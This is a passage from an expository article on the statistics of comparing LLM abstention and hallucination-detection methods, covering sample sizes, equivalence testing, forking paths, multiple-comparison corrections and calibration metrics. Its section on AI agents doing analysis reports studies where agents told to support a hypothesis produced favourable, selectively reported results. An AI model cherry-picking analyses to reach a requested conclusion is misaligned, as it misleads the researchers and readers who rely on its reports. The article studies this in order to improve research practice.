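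Kotawala also warns about the shortcut of multiplying an unpaired sample size by one minus the correlation between the two methods' scores. This works only if the unpaired size was calculated from both methods' variances. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, a formula with both variances gives 1,471 questions per method, and multiplying by 0.70 gives 1,030, close to the correct 1,028. A formula with only one variance gives 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515, about half the number needed.

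These sample sizes assume that both methods answer every question. With abstention, a gap of δ in selective risk is only coverage × δ when measured over all questions. If *D* is the share of all questions on which exactly one method gives a wrong answer, the requirement at matched coverage becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (*D* / (coverage × δ)² − 1)

In the example with two selectors, coverage is 70% and *D* is 4%. Detecting a 2-point gap in selective risk would take about 1,600 questions. If the true gap is 1.4 points, as measured, detecting it would take about 3,100 questions, and a test of 1,000 questions would detect it only about a third of the time.

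A small test can also exaggerate the differences it detects. With 40 disagreements, a measured gap must be at least 2 points to be significant. If the true gap is 1.4 points, every significant result in A's favour will overstate it by at least 40%. A paper that reports the comparison only when A does significantly better will make A look better than it is.

For the same reason, a barely significant result doesn't show that the test was large enough. Kotawala cites a gap of 0.46 points between two models on HellaSwag, a test with 10,042 questions. The approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact p-value was 0.054. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would require a test about twice as large.

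### More questions or more replies per question

A researcher who can't get more questions can ask each one several times. Wang distinguishes the noise due to which questions are sampled from the noise due to variation in a model's replies to the same question. Averaging over replies reduces only the second kind, but that kind is often the larger one when similar models are compared. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the accuracies of two typical models at about 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

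Repeated replies to the same question don't count as new questions. A researcher who collects ten replies to each of 200 questions has 200 groups of ten, and should average within each group or use the clustered formula. If the two selectors only rank one fixed set of saved answers, averaging helps only if the researcher generates new answers and applies both selectors again.

Adding questions or replies will not remove errors that come from the choice of grading model or prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for these choices. As the sample grew, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed around an estimate that was still slightly off.

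All of these paired methods need results for each question. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions, but had only their overall accuracies and so had to use an unpaired test. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas notes that a paired test might have found fewer non-significant gaps.

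### Seventeen wins in 27 comparisons

Papers often summarise many experiments by counting a method's wins. Zhang and colleagues report that TAPS, which trains a model for accuracy and then applies a confidence threshold, had a lower risk than TruthRL's abstention training in 17 of 27 comparisons at matched coverage. They give no confidence intervals or repeated training runs.

A sign test on this count gives a p-value of about 0.25, because in 27 fair coin tosses, either heads or tails comes up at least 17 times about 25% of the time. TAPS would have needed 20 wins for a p-value below 0.05.

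Even that calculation wrongly treats the 27 comparisons as independent. They cover nine combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, the same TAPS model is compared on the same test questions with three versions of TruthRL that use different rewards for abstaining. TAPS won all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, but only four of nine on each of the other two models.

The mean advantage of 1.49 points adds some evidence, because a sign test ignores the size of each win. TAPS's wins averaged 3.3 points and its losses 1.7. But averaging over the three versions of TruthRL leaves nine differences, of which only five favour TAPS. A 95% *t* interval for their mean runs from −1.1 to 4.1 points. Much of the advantage comes from Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where TAPS was ahead by 8.8 points on average. Without that combination, the mean would be 0.6.

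Tests on individual questions would be much more informative, since the test sets have between 3,610 and 11,313 questions. On PopQA with the default reward, TAPS and TruthRL each answered about 1,800 questions with Qwen3-8B, and TAPS's risk was 6.5 points lower. This difference is more than four standard errors even without pairing, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it. But a win with Qwen2.5 on PopQA reflects a difference of only about two answers, and one with Llama on TriviaQA about five. The results are good evidence that TAPS did better with Qwen3-8B on PopQA, but not that it generally beats TruthRL.

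### No significant difference is not equivalence

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two methods perform equally well. In the example with two selectors, the interval of −0.3 to 3.2 points includes both zero and a gap of 3 points. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* compared abstention training with and without labels on 700 questions and detected no difference in hallucination. But at coverages of 15% to 50%, each error rate came from roughly 105 to 350 answers, so a difference of several points could have gone undetected.

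To show equivalence, a researcher first has to state how large a difference would matter. This equivalence margin might be 2 percentage points of selective risk for a trivia app and much less for a medical service. The usual procedure tests separately whether the difference is below the upper margin and above the lower one, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margins.

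For the 25–15 split, the 90% interval runs from −0.1 to 2.9 points. With a 2-point margin, this shows neither a significant difference between the selectors nor equivalence, so the researcher needs more questions. If the 40 errors had split 20 to 20, the interval would have been −1.5 to 1.5, which would show equivalence within 2 points but not within 1.

Showing that two selectors are equivalent can take even more questions than showing that one is better. If the two are truly equal, and the coverage and rate of disagreement stay the same, it takes about 1,750 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, and about 7,000 for a 1-point margin.

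Sometimes a researcher only needs to show that a method that uses less compute isn't much worse, and then only one side of the interval matters. Suppose selector A is a probe that needs a single reply and B samples ten replies per question. At the 5% level, the 25–15 split shows that A's selective risk is at most about 0.1 points higher than B's. That may be enough to choose A, even though the split doesn't show that A is better. If B were the one that used less compute, the same data would be consistent with its risk being as much as 2.9 points higher than A's.

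The researcher has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the results. The width of Phalod's interval for Phi-2 on TruthfulQA implies a 90% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the difference in AUROC between the self-check and the average log-probability. The result would be inconclusive with a margin of 0.05, but the two methods would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.10, so someone who chose the margin afterwards could report either result. Detecting a true difference of 0.02 with 80% power would take about 15 times as many questions.

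*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies this approach to changes in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. The method fixes equivalence bounds in advance, and when it detects no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed. It also compares two independent samples of replies from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

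A researcher comparing abstention methods could run the same check by generating two sets of replies from one system and comparing them as if they came from different methods. If much more than 5% of such comparisons show a significant difference, the standard error is too small or the analysis is wrong in some other way.

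## What do repeated tuning and choice among analyses do to the evidence?

The p-values and sample sizes so far assume that the researcher chose one comparison before seeing any results. Most researchers try several versions of a method and several ways of measuring it, and the results influence which ones they report. A p-value of 0.03 for a comparison picked this way is weaker evidence than the same p-value for a comparison fixed in advance.

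### Forking paths

This problem can arise even if the researcher runs only one test. The researcher may look at the data and choose a reasonable test, but would have chosen a different, equally reasonable one if the data had looked different. These unused alternatives are the forking paths in the title of Gelman and Loken's *The garden of forking paths* (2013). Gelman and Loken think this is much more common than "fishing", which means running many tests and reporting the best result.

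A p-value describes what would happen over repeated samples. Researchers who work this way would have run different tests on other samples, each with its own chance of a false positive, even though they often say, truthfully, that they ran a single analysis.

Suppose a new abstention method does no better than a baseline on 1,000 trivia questions overall, but looks clearly better on questions about people. The researcher reasons that models often confuse people with similar names, tests only those questions and gets a p-value of 0.03. If the advantage had appeared on questions about dates, the researcher could have argued that models find numbers hard to remember, and tested those instead. Because the researcher could have justified testing either subset, the method had more than one chance to succeed.

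An abstention study offers many such choices:

| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Confidence score (the estimator) | average log-probability, semantic entropy, a probe |
| Replies sampled per question | 5, 10 or 20 |
| Temperature (how random the replies are) | 0.5, 0.7 or 1.0 |
| Layer of the model that a probe reads | middle or last |
| Prompt | with or without an instruction to abstain |
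| Threshold | set for 70%, 80% or 90% coverage |
| Reward for abstaining in training | −0.5, 0 or +0.5 |
| Checkpoint (saved stage of training) | the last, or the best on validation data |
| Metric | AURC, AUROC or risk at one coverage |
| Questions included | all, or only unambiguous ones |
| Averaging | over questions or over datasets |

Two options for each of these eleven choices would give 2,048 combinations, although not every choice applies to every method. The choice of judge adds more.

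### How much better the best of 20 settings looks

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a method that is no better than the baseline. Each measured improvement has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best setting will appear to beat the baseline by about 3.7 points on average.

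| Settings tried | Average apparent gain of the best | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 23% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 40% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 64% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 99% |

The last column is 1 − 0.95^*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* useless settings looks significantly better or worse than the baseline. The chance that at least one of 20 such settings looks significantly *better* is 40%.

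Scores for settings tested on the same questions are usually correlated, because a sample of easy questions raises all of them. Choosing the best setting gains nothing from luck that all the settings share. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the apparent gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 20 settings and a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 2.6 points, and the chance of a false positive falls from 64% to 42%. With a correlation of 0.8, the gain is 1.7 points and the chance of a false positive is 22%. Neighbouring thresholds on one set of answers may be more strongly correlated than this, while results on separate datasets may be nearly independent.

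Tuning is still worth doing, because settings often differ in quality. Suppose their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement adds a standard error of 2 points. The best of 20 will look 5.3 points better than the average setting but really be about 2.6 points better. The researcher is right to choose it, but should not report the score used to choose it as its performance.

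Gelman and Loken note that multiple comparisons matter much less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. An improvement of 10 points with a standard error of 2 has a p-value of about 0.0000006. Multiplying this by 20 to correct for a search over 20 settings raises it to only about 0.00001. But many comparisons between abstention methods involve differences of 1 to 3 points, which such a search can easily produce by chance.

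### Unequal tuning

A paper's new method usually gets more tuning than the methods it is compared with. In the example above, trying 20 settings of the new method and one of the baseline on the same test questions gives the new method an unfair advantage of 3.7 points. Trying five settings of the baseline reduces that advantage to 1.4 points, and trying 20 removes it on average, although both measured error rates will still be too low.

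Testing on new questions removes the part of this advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from better settings. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their settings really vary in quality as above. If one method is tuned over 20 settings, it will beat an average setting of the other by about 2.6 points on new questions. Other researchers could reproduce this difference, but it comes from the tuning.

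*On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Gu and Hopkins, 2023) is an early study that handled tuning carefully. Gu and Hopkins compared ways for a text classifier based on BERT, an older language model, to decide when to abstain. They trained on half of each task's training set, tuned on the other half, and kept separate examples for the final results. They ran five trials of each setting on three tasks. They then fixed the settings and ran ten trials on each of six tasks, with a different random seed each time.

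The simplest confidence score was the probability the classifier assigned to its chosen label. Monte Carlo Dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off, beat this score in an estimated 62% to 85% of trials on a measure equivalent to AUROC.

That 95% interval is about as wide as 60 independent trials would give. But the ten trials on each task shared the same test examples, so the result is less certain to hold on other tasks than the interval suggests. Gu and Hopkins also tried more settings for some methods than for others, with three for Monte Carlo Dropout, four for a method that penalises ranking errors in training, and six for one that compares each example with its nearest neighbours. This probably mattered little, because they chose settings on separate data and found only small differences between the settings of most methods.

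Giving each method the same number of tuning attempts may not tune them equally. Twenty settings may cover one adjustable value thoroughly but barely explore a method with five. Researchers can report how each method performs on new questions after 1, 5 and 20 tuning attempts, so that readers can compare methods at the number of attempts they could make themselves.

### A winner that changes with the averaging

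*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 scores for detecting hallucinations, any of which could serve as a confidence score for abstention. One dataset, Long-Text QA, has 30 sets of questions about financial and regulatory documents. The paper used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests a detector on each part after training it on the other four.

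They calculated AUROC in two ways. One takes the AUROC within each fold and averages the five values. The other pools all 30 predictions and calculates a single AUROC. Two methods trade places, on replies from GPT-4.1-mini:

| Method | Average of five folds | Pooled predictions | 95% interval for the pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Hybrid | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| CoCoA SP | 0.683 | 0.728 | 0.53 to 0.92 |

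Gated Hybrid ranks first of the 13 methods when results are averaged across folds, but CoCoA SP ranks first when the predictions are pooled. Gated Hybrid uses the spread of meanings among ten replies, and switches to a trained classifier when all ten mean the same thing. CoCoA SP needs no training. It multiplies a reply's improbability by how much its meaning differs from that of the model's other replies.

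The reversal is less surprising given how few comparisons there are. The pooled values imply that the 30 replies split into 14 of one kind and 16 of the other, which gives 224 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct reply. The fold average uses only the roughly 44 pairs that fall within the same fold, so each pair changes it by about 0.02, and Gated Hybrid's lead of 0.048 amounts to about two pairs. Pooling uses all 224 pairs but compares scores from classifiers trained on different data. Both calculations are defensible, so a researcher who favoured either method could have reported that method as the winner.

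Pawar and colleagues published both calculations, and the leading type of method is the same under both on six of their seven datasets. They warn against reading much into close rankings. On all seven datasets, the leading method's interval overlaps that of at least one competitor.

They also repeated the analysis with 15 combinations of two settings: how similar two replies must be to count as having the same meaning, and how strongly the classifiers are discouraged from overfitting. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for their two types of trained detector, each averaged over its versions. Stacked detectors use a classifier for every question. TopK, an untrained score based on word probabilities, does not depend on either setting.

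| Dataset | Stacked | Gated | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | 0.731 to 0.748 | 0.590 to 0.648 | 0.735 |
| HotpotQA | 0.566 to 0.599 | 0.472 to 0.640 | 0.656 |
| Long-Text QA | 0.485 to 0.624 | 0.574 to 0.683 | 0.705 |

On AA Omni Finance, a set of 200 finance and law questions, Stacked is slightly better or slightly worse than TopK depending on the similarity threshold. On HotpotQA, Gated ranges from slightly worse than chance to nearly as good as TopK. Reporting only one threshold would hide this variation. For the main results, Pawar and colleagues chose the threshold on separate validation data. Their choice puts Gated at or near the top of its range on HotpotQA and Long-Text QA but in the lower half on AA Omni Finance, so there is no consistent sign that they picked the most favorable threshold.

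The same set of results puts CoCoA SP behind TopK on Long-Text QA only because it lists a fold average for CoCoA SP (0.683) and a pooled value for TopK (0.705). CoCoA SP is ahead when both values are fold averages (0.683 to 0.681) and when both are pooled (0.728 to 0.705).

Counting wins can also favour a method that comes in more versions. A Stacked detector came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and TopK did so in 5, but Stacked had three versions in each comparison and TopK had one. The three versions usually score alike, so the extra chances probably explain only a small part of the gap.

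### Corrections for multiple tests

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, like the shared error budget for certified thresholds. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025 to be significant. Each comparison then needs about 1.9 times as many questions to keep 80% power.

Holm's correction gives the same protection but is less strict. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, however the tests are correlated.

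The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. For *m* tests and a target rate of 5%, it compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

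Pawar and colleagues give uncorrected p-values for 12 of their methods, testing whether each method's score separates hallucinated replies from correct ones. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, nine are below 0.05. The five smallest remain significant after both corrections, and the table shows the next five.

| Rank | Method | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
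| 6 | TopK | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.025 |
| 7 | SE UEigV | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.029 |
| 8 | SE Hybrid | 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.033 |
| 9 | Gated Hybrid | 0.029 | 0.0125 | 0.038 |
| 10 | Stacked Spectral | 0.215 | 0.0167 | 0.042 |

Six methods pass Holm's correction, and all nine pass Benjamini-Hochberg. On Long-Text QA, only CoCoA SP has a p-value below 0.05, at 0.036, and it passes neither correction. Twelve independent tests of useless scores would produce at least one p-value that low more than a third of the time.

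Holm's correction is appropriate when a paper will make a firm claim about each significant result. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening many scores to find a few worth testing again, but its error control doesn't apply to a single result that a researcher picks from the list and presents alone.

Bonferroni and Holm can be too strict when settings are highly correlated, because 20 nearly identical tests don't provide 20 separate chances of a false positive. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, recommend a method that measures how much the search could have produced by chance. For a comparison of abstention methods at matched coverage, it would work as follows:

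1. For every setting, calculate the difference between the new method and the baseline on each question, and find the smallest p-value over all the settings.
2. For each question, toss a coin. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of that question's difference in every setting at once.
3. Recalculate all the p-values and record the smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The adjusted p-value is the share of repetitions whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the original one.

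Reversing the sign in all settings at once preserves the correlation between settings. If 20 settings have a correlation of 0.8 and the smallest p-value is 0.05, this method gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.22, while the Bonferroni correction gives 1.

Mandl and colleagues give the example of a study that tested many foods and linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. When critics randomly shuffled the babies' sexes and repeated all the tests, a p-value that small appeared in about 28% of the shuffles.

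The adjustment requires results on each question for every setting the researcher tried. It also offers only what statisticians call weak control, which limits false positives when no setting is truly better than the baseline. A significant result is therefore good evidence that some setting helps, but weaker evidence that any particular one does.

### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2024) disputes that choosing among analyses usually raises the rate of false positives, arguing in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* that the relevant rate depends on the claim. The formula 1 − (1 − α)^*k*, where α is the significance level of each test, gives the rate for a claim that a significant result in any of *k* tests would support. If the claim rests on one test, *k* is 1 and the rate is α, typically 5%, whatever other tests the researcher ran or left out of the paper.

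In Rubin's example, a researcher tests for a gender difference in liking ice cream in several European countries and reports only the result for France. This may bias a claim about Europe, but the French test has the same error rate as if the researcher had studied only France. On this view, a paper that claims only that semantic entropy with ten replies beats a baseline on TriviaQA needs no correction for other scores or datasets. Rubin accepts that selective reporting can mislead, but attributes the harm to misinterpretation.

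In a review of Rubin's argument, the statistician Jelle Goeman replies that it rests on a common misunderstanding. Textbooks often introduce corrections for multiple testing with an example in which 20 colours of jelly bean are all harmless, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to cause acne. Readers may conclude that corrections concern only the joint hypothesis that no colour causes acne. But Holm's correction also covers claims about individual colours. If three colours do cause acne, it still limits the chance of wrongly concluding that any of the other 17 does.

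Selective publication also raises the false positive rate that matters to readers, which is the rate among published results. Suppose a researcher tests 20 independent, useless settings and always publishes the one with the smallest p-value. Over all such studies, a test of any one setting, such as setting 7, gives a false positive 5% of the time, as Rubin says. But among the studies that publish setting 7 because it had the smallest p-value, the result is significant 64% of the time.

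Rubin's argument also concerns only the error rates of tests, so the best of 20 equal settings is still overestimated by 3.7 points. Papers on abstention also rarely limit their claims to one setting. If a paper claims that a method "reduces hallucination" and would have made the same claim with any of several scores or datasets, it needs a correction even under Rubin's own rule.

### Keeping the choice and the test apart

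A researcher who chooses the setting on one set of questions and tests it once on another needs no correction, however many settings they tried on the first set. However, this leaves fewer questions for the test. Holding back half of 2,000 questions for it makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large as testing on all of them. To keep the same precision, the researcher needs twice as many questions, close to the 1.9 times needed with a Bonferroni correction for 20 settings.

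The test set protects against selection only as long as the researcher doesn't act on the result. If the researcher changes the prompt after a disappointing score and runs the test again, the test set has become part of the tuning data. Public benchmarks are especially prone to this because many groups have already chosen their methods partly by how well those methods scored on the same questions.

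Nested cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. The researcher divides the questions into, say, five outer folds. For each fold, the researcher chooses a setting by cross-validation within the other four, trains a final model on those four with that setting, and tests it on the fold left out. Every question is therefore used once to test a setting that was chosen without it. With 20 settings and five inner folds, this takes 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 training runs to choose the settings and 5 more for the final models. That is easy for a small probe on saved answers, but usually takes far too much compute for abstention training. The outer folds may also lead to different settings, so the result describes the tuning procedure rather than one finished system.

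An analysis plan fixed in advance settles choices that tuning data can't, such as which metric counts as the main result. For an abstention study, it could specify the baseline, the coverage, the test questions, and how to average scores and treat ties. Mandl and colleagues observe that such plans are standard in clinical trials, though critics dispute whether even those are detailed enough. They also note that exploratory work is harder to plan.

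Plans that allow exceptions give less protection against false positives. Rubin (2024) argues that if researchers may change the procedure when a sample violates an assumption, forking paths return and raise the false positive rate by an unknown amount. A plan can reduce this risk by stating what researchers will do in each foreseeable case, for example that they will test at 60% coverage if a trained model answers fewer than 70% of the questions.

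Researchers can instead report every setting, as Zhang and colleagues did for TruthRL's three abstention rewards. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of setting. Mandl and colleagues warn that reporting everything can be confusing and leave no clear conclusion, particularly when the results conflict. Full reporting also depends on researchers remembering what they tried and being willing to disclose it.

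Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed researchers about the analyses behind nine published studies, mostly on how people use computers. Of the reasons the researchers gave for trying an alternative analysis, 45% were to get a more desirable result. One researcher had tried three settings and kept those that "looked slightly better". Another 30% were that the original plan had failed, and only 16% were to check whether the conclusion was robust. These are shares of the reasons given in nine interviews, so they don't show how common each practice is. Reasons for leaving analyses out of the paper included unwelcome results, doubts about the analyses' correctness, and pressure from co-authors.

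### When AI agents do the analysis

AI agents can now carry out whole data analyses, which makes it easy to try hundreds of them. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) studied what happens when many agents analyse the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In an earlier study, 29 human teams analysed this dataset, and their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

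ForkSCOPE uses language models to extract each decision from the code of an analysis and to group decisions that answer the same question. People check the doubtful cases. Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 analyses by agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 by human teams, and found about 18 decisions per analysis. They call a choice pivotal if it came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and the answers varied substantially among them. They found 17 pivotal choices, though that number depends on these cutoffs.

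Of the 17 choices, the method for estimating standard errors was most strongly associated with the agents' verdicts. But when tested on analyses left out of the fit, all 17 together predicted only about 26% of the variation in verdicts and 3% of the variation in effect size. Listing the main choices was therefore not enough to explain why the analyses disagreed.

The agents' analyses came from a study by Bertran and colleagues, which Balaji and colleagues summarise. Some agents had neutral instructions, while others were told to find as much support for the hypothesis as possible. Their conclusions varied about as much as those of human analysts. Even among analyses that a separate AI reviewer had judged sound, the conclusions depended on the model and the instructions. Checking each analysis for errors therefore can't reveal that someone ran 200 analyses and published the most favourable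 one. The same would apply to an agent told to show that a new abstention method works.

Agents leave a more complete record than most people, because their code and logs can be saved automatically. The written reports can't replace that record. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions that Balaji and colleagues found in the code were missing from the accompanying text. From the text alone, they could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'.

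## How much data does a calibration claim need?

Papers on abstention often report better calibration alongside fewer hallucinations. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. Better calibration is not evidence of better abstention, because how well a threshold separates correct answers from wrong ones depends only on how the confidence scores rank them. For example, a system that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold.

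A poorly calibrated system can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and states 52% confidence for every correct answer and 51% for every wrong one. A threshold between the two values would remove every error, even though the system understates its accuracy by about 28 points.

Real confidence scores can also be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares several scores for about 10,700 answers from a small open model, mostly to questions about a supplied passage. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for four of these scores. The typed-decision model is a separate model that outputs a probability instead of text.

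| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of internal activations | 22 points | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Average log-probability of the answer | 11 points | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Typed-decision model | 7 points | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Model's own stated confidence | 7 points | 0.57 | 0.0% |

The probe has the worst calibration but is by far the most useful for abstention. Alves and Vermeersch then applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert the old scores into new ones. This reduced the probe's ECE from 22 points to 0.6 but didn't change the ranking of the answers, so the system would decline the same questions at any given coverage.

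Other ways of improving calibration can make abstention worse. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that recalibrating scores in bins gave the lowest ECE but harmed the ranking. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies models that interpret other models' activations. It found that raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered one model's ECE from 14.7 to 10.3 points but also lowered its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.81. For another model, both measures improved.

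### How ECE works

To calculate ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *n* is the total. The table shows 100 answers from a system that uses only five confidence levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
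|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 65% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 85% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 5 points | 2.0 |

ECE is the sum of the last column, 7.0 points. The system looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated system with the same confidences would have an average ECE of 6.3 points on a test of this size. Even if 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct in the long run, a sample of 20 will often contain 13 or 17 correct answers instead of 15. ECE counts both as a gap of 10 points, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel across bins.

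Noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated system an average ECE of about 0.8 × *s* × √(*B*/*n*), where *B* is the number of equally filled bins and *s* is the average of √(*p*(1 − *p*)) over the stated confidences *p*. The next table applies this formula to a system whose confidences are spread evenly from 60% to 100%, so it is right 80% of the time.

| Answers | 5 bins | 15 bins | 30 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
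| 500 | 2.9 points | 5.1 points | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |

With 15 bins, reducing the noise to 1 point would take about 13,000 answers. A system with a reported ECE of 5 points on 500 questions may therefore be perfectly calibrated. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in simulations that this upward bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models. When the true gap in a bin is large, noise is about as likely to shrink it as to widen it.

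### How the bins change the result

Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide real miscalibration. Suppose system A states 87% confidence for every answer and is right 82% of the time. System B states 82% confidence for half its answers and is right on 92% of them, and states 88% for the other half and is right on 78% of them. If one bin covers 80% to 90%, B's underconfidence and overconfidence cancel, so its ECE is zero, while A's is 5 points. Splitting the bin at 85% raises B's ECE to 10 points and leaves A's at 5, which reverses the ranking.

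In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can understate the calibration error but never overstate it. For one image classifier, the measured error was about 2 points with 15 bins, but at least twice as large with finer bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test.

The type of bin also affects the estimate. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence, while equal-mass bins each contain the same number of answers. If all confidences fall between 60% and 100%, nine of 15 equal-width bins would be empty, and the noise on 500 answers would be about 3.2 points, compared with 5.1 if all 15 were filled. But Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins more accurate in simulations modelled on real image classifiers, so the better choice can depend on how the confidences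 are distributed.

They also tested whether the choice of estimator affects which recalibration method looks best. Choosing among three methods by standard ECE gave the best one for three of ten image classifiers. Choosing by their own estimator, which uses as many equal-mass bins as it can while accuracy still rises from bin to bin, gave the best one for seven. They judged which method was best from curves fitted to the data, so the comparison depends on those fits.

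The choice of binning rule can change the size of a method's advantage without changing the ranking. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) calculated ECE with five binning rules. Before recalibration, ECE ranged from 13.3 to 15.6 points. Two recalibration methods ranked in the same order under every rule, but the better one's advantage ranged from 1.4 to 3.5 points.

### The Brier score

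The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all questions, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Because the score is an average, sampling noise doesn't bias it upward, and the paired standard errors and sample-size formulas for error rates also apply to it.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

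Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy *a*. It is high when the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), which depends only on accuracy. For the 100 answers above, the Brier score is 0.0055 − 0.0174 + 0.1824 = 0.1705, where the terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty in that order. A system that stated its average accuracy of 76% every time would score 0.1824.

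Resolution is the part of the Brier score most relevant to abstention, and the total score can hide it. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the probe's Brier score was 0.16, no better than stating the average accuracy for every answer, because its poor reliability (0.07) cancelled out its high resolution (0.064). After rescaling, its score fell to 0.09, the best of any method. Rescaling barely improved the model's stated confidence, which still scored 0.15 because its resolution was only 0.012.

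Brier scores are harder to compare across models because the uncertainty term changes with accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time can score 0.0475 by assigning 95% confidence to every answer, although this does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Correcting for noise

Debiased estimators subtract the part of the calibration error that noise would be expected to produce. For each bin, the corrected squared gap is

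(accuracy_b − confidence_b)² − accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b) / (*n*_b − 1)

The researcher averages these values, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and takes the square root. For the 100 answers above, the average falls from 0.0055 to −0.0049. A true squared error can't be negative, so the estimate is zero, and the apparent overconfidence could be entirely noise. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one.

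The correction applies to squared gaps, so the square root of the corrected value is not directly comparable with ordinary ECE, which averages absolute gaps. The correction also can't account for errors that cancel within a bin. Some newer estimators avoid fixed bins. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a function that predicts the true accuracy at each confidence level, but its estimate can be wrong where the function puts that accuracy on the wrong side of the stated confidence.

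### Intervals and tests near zero

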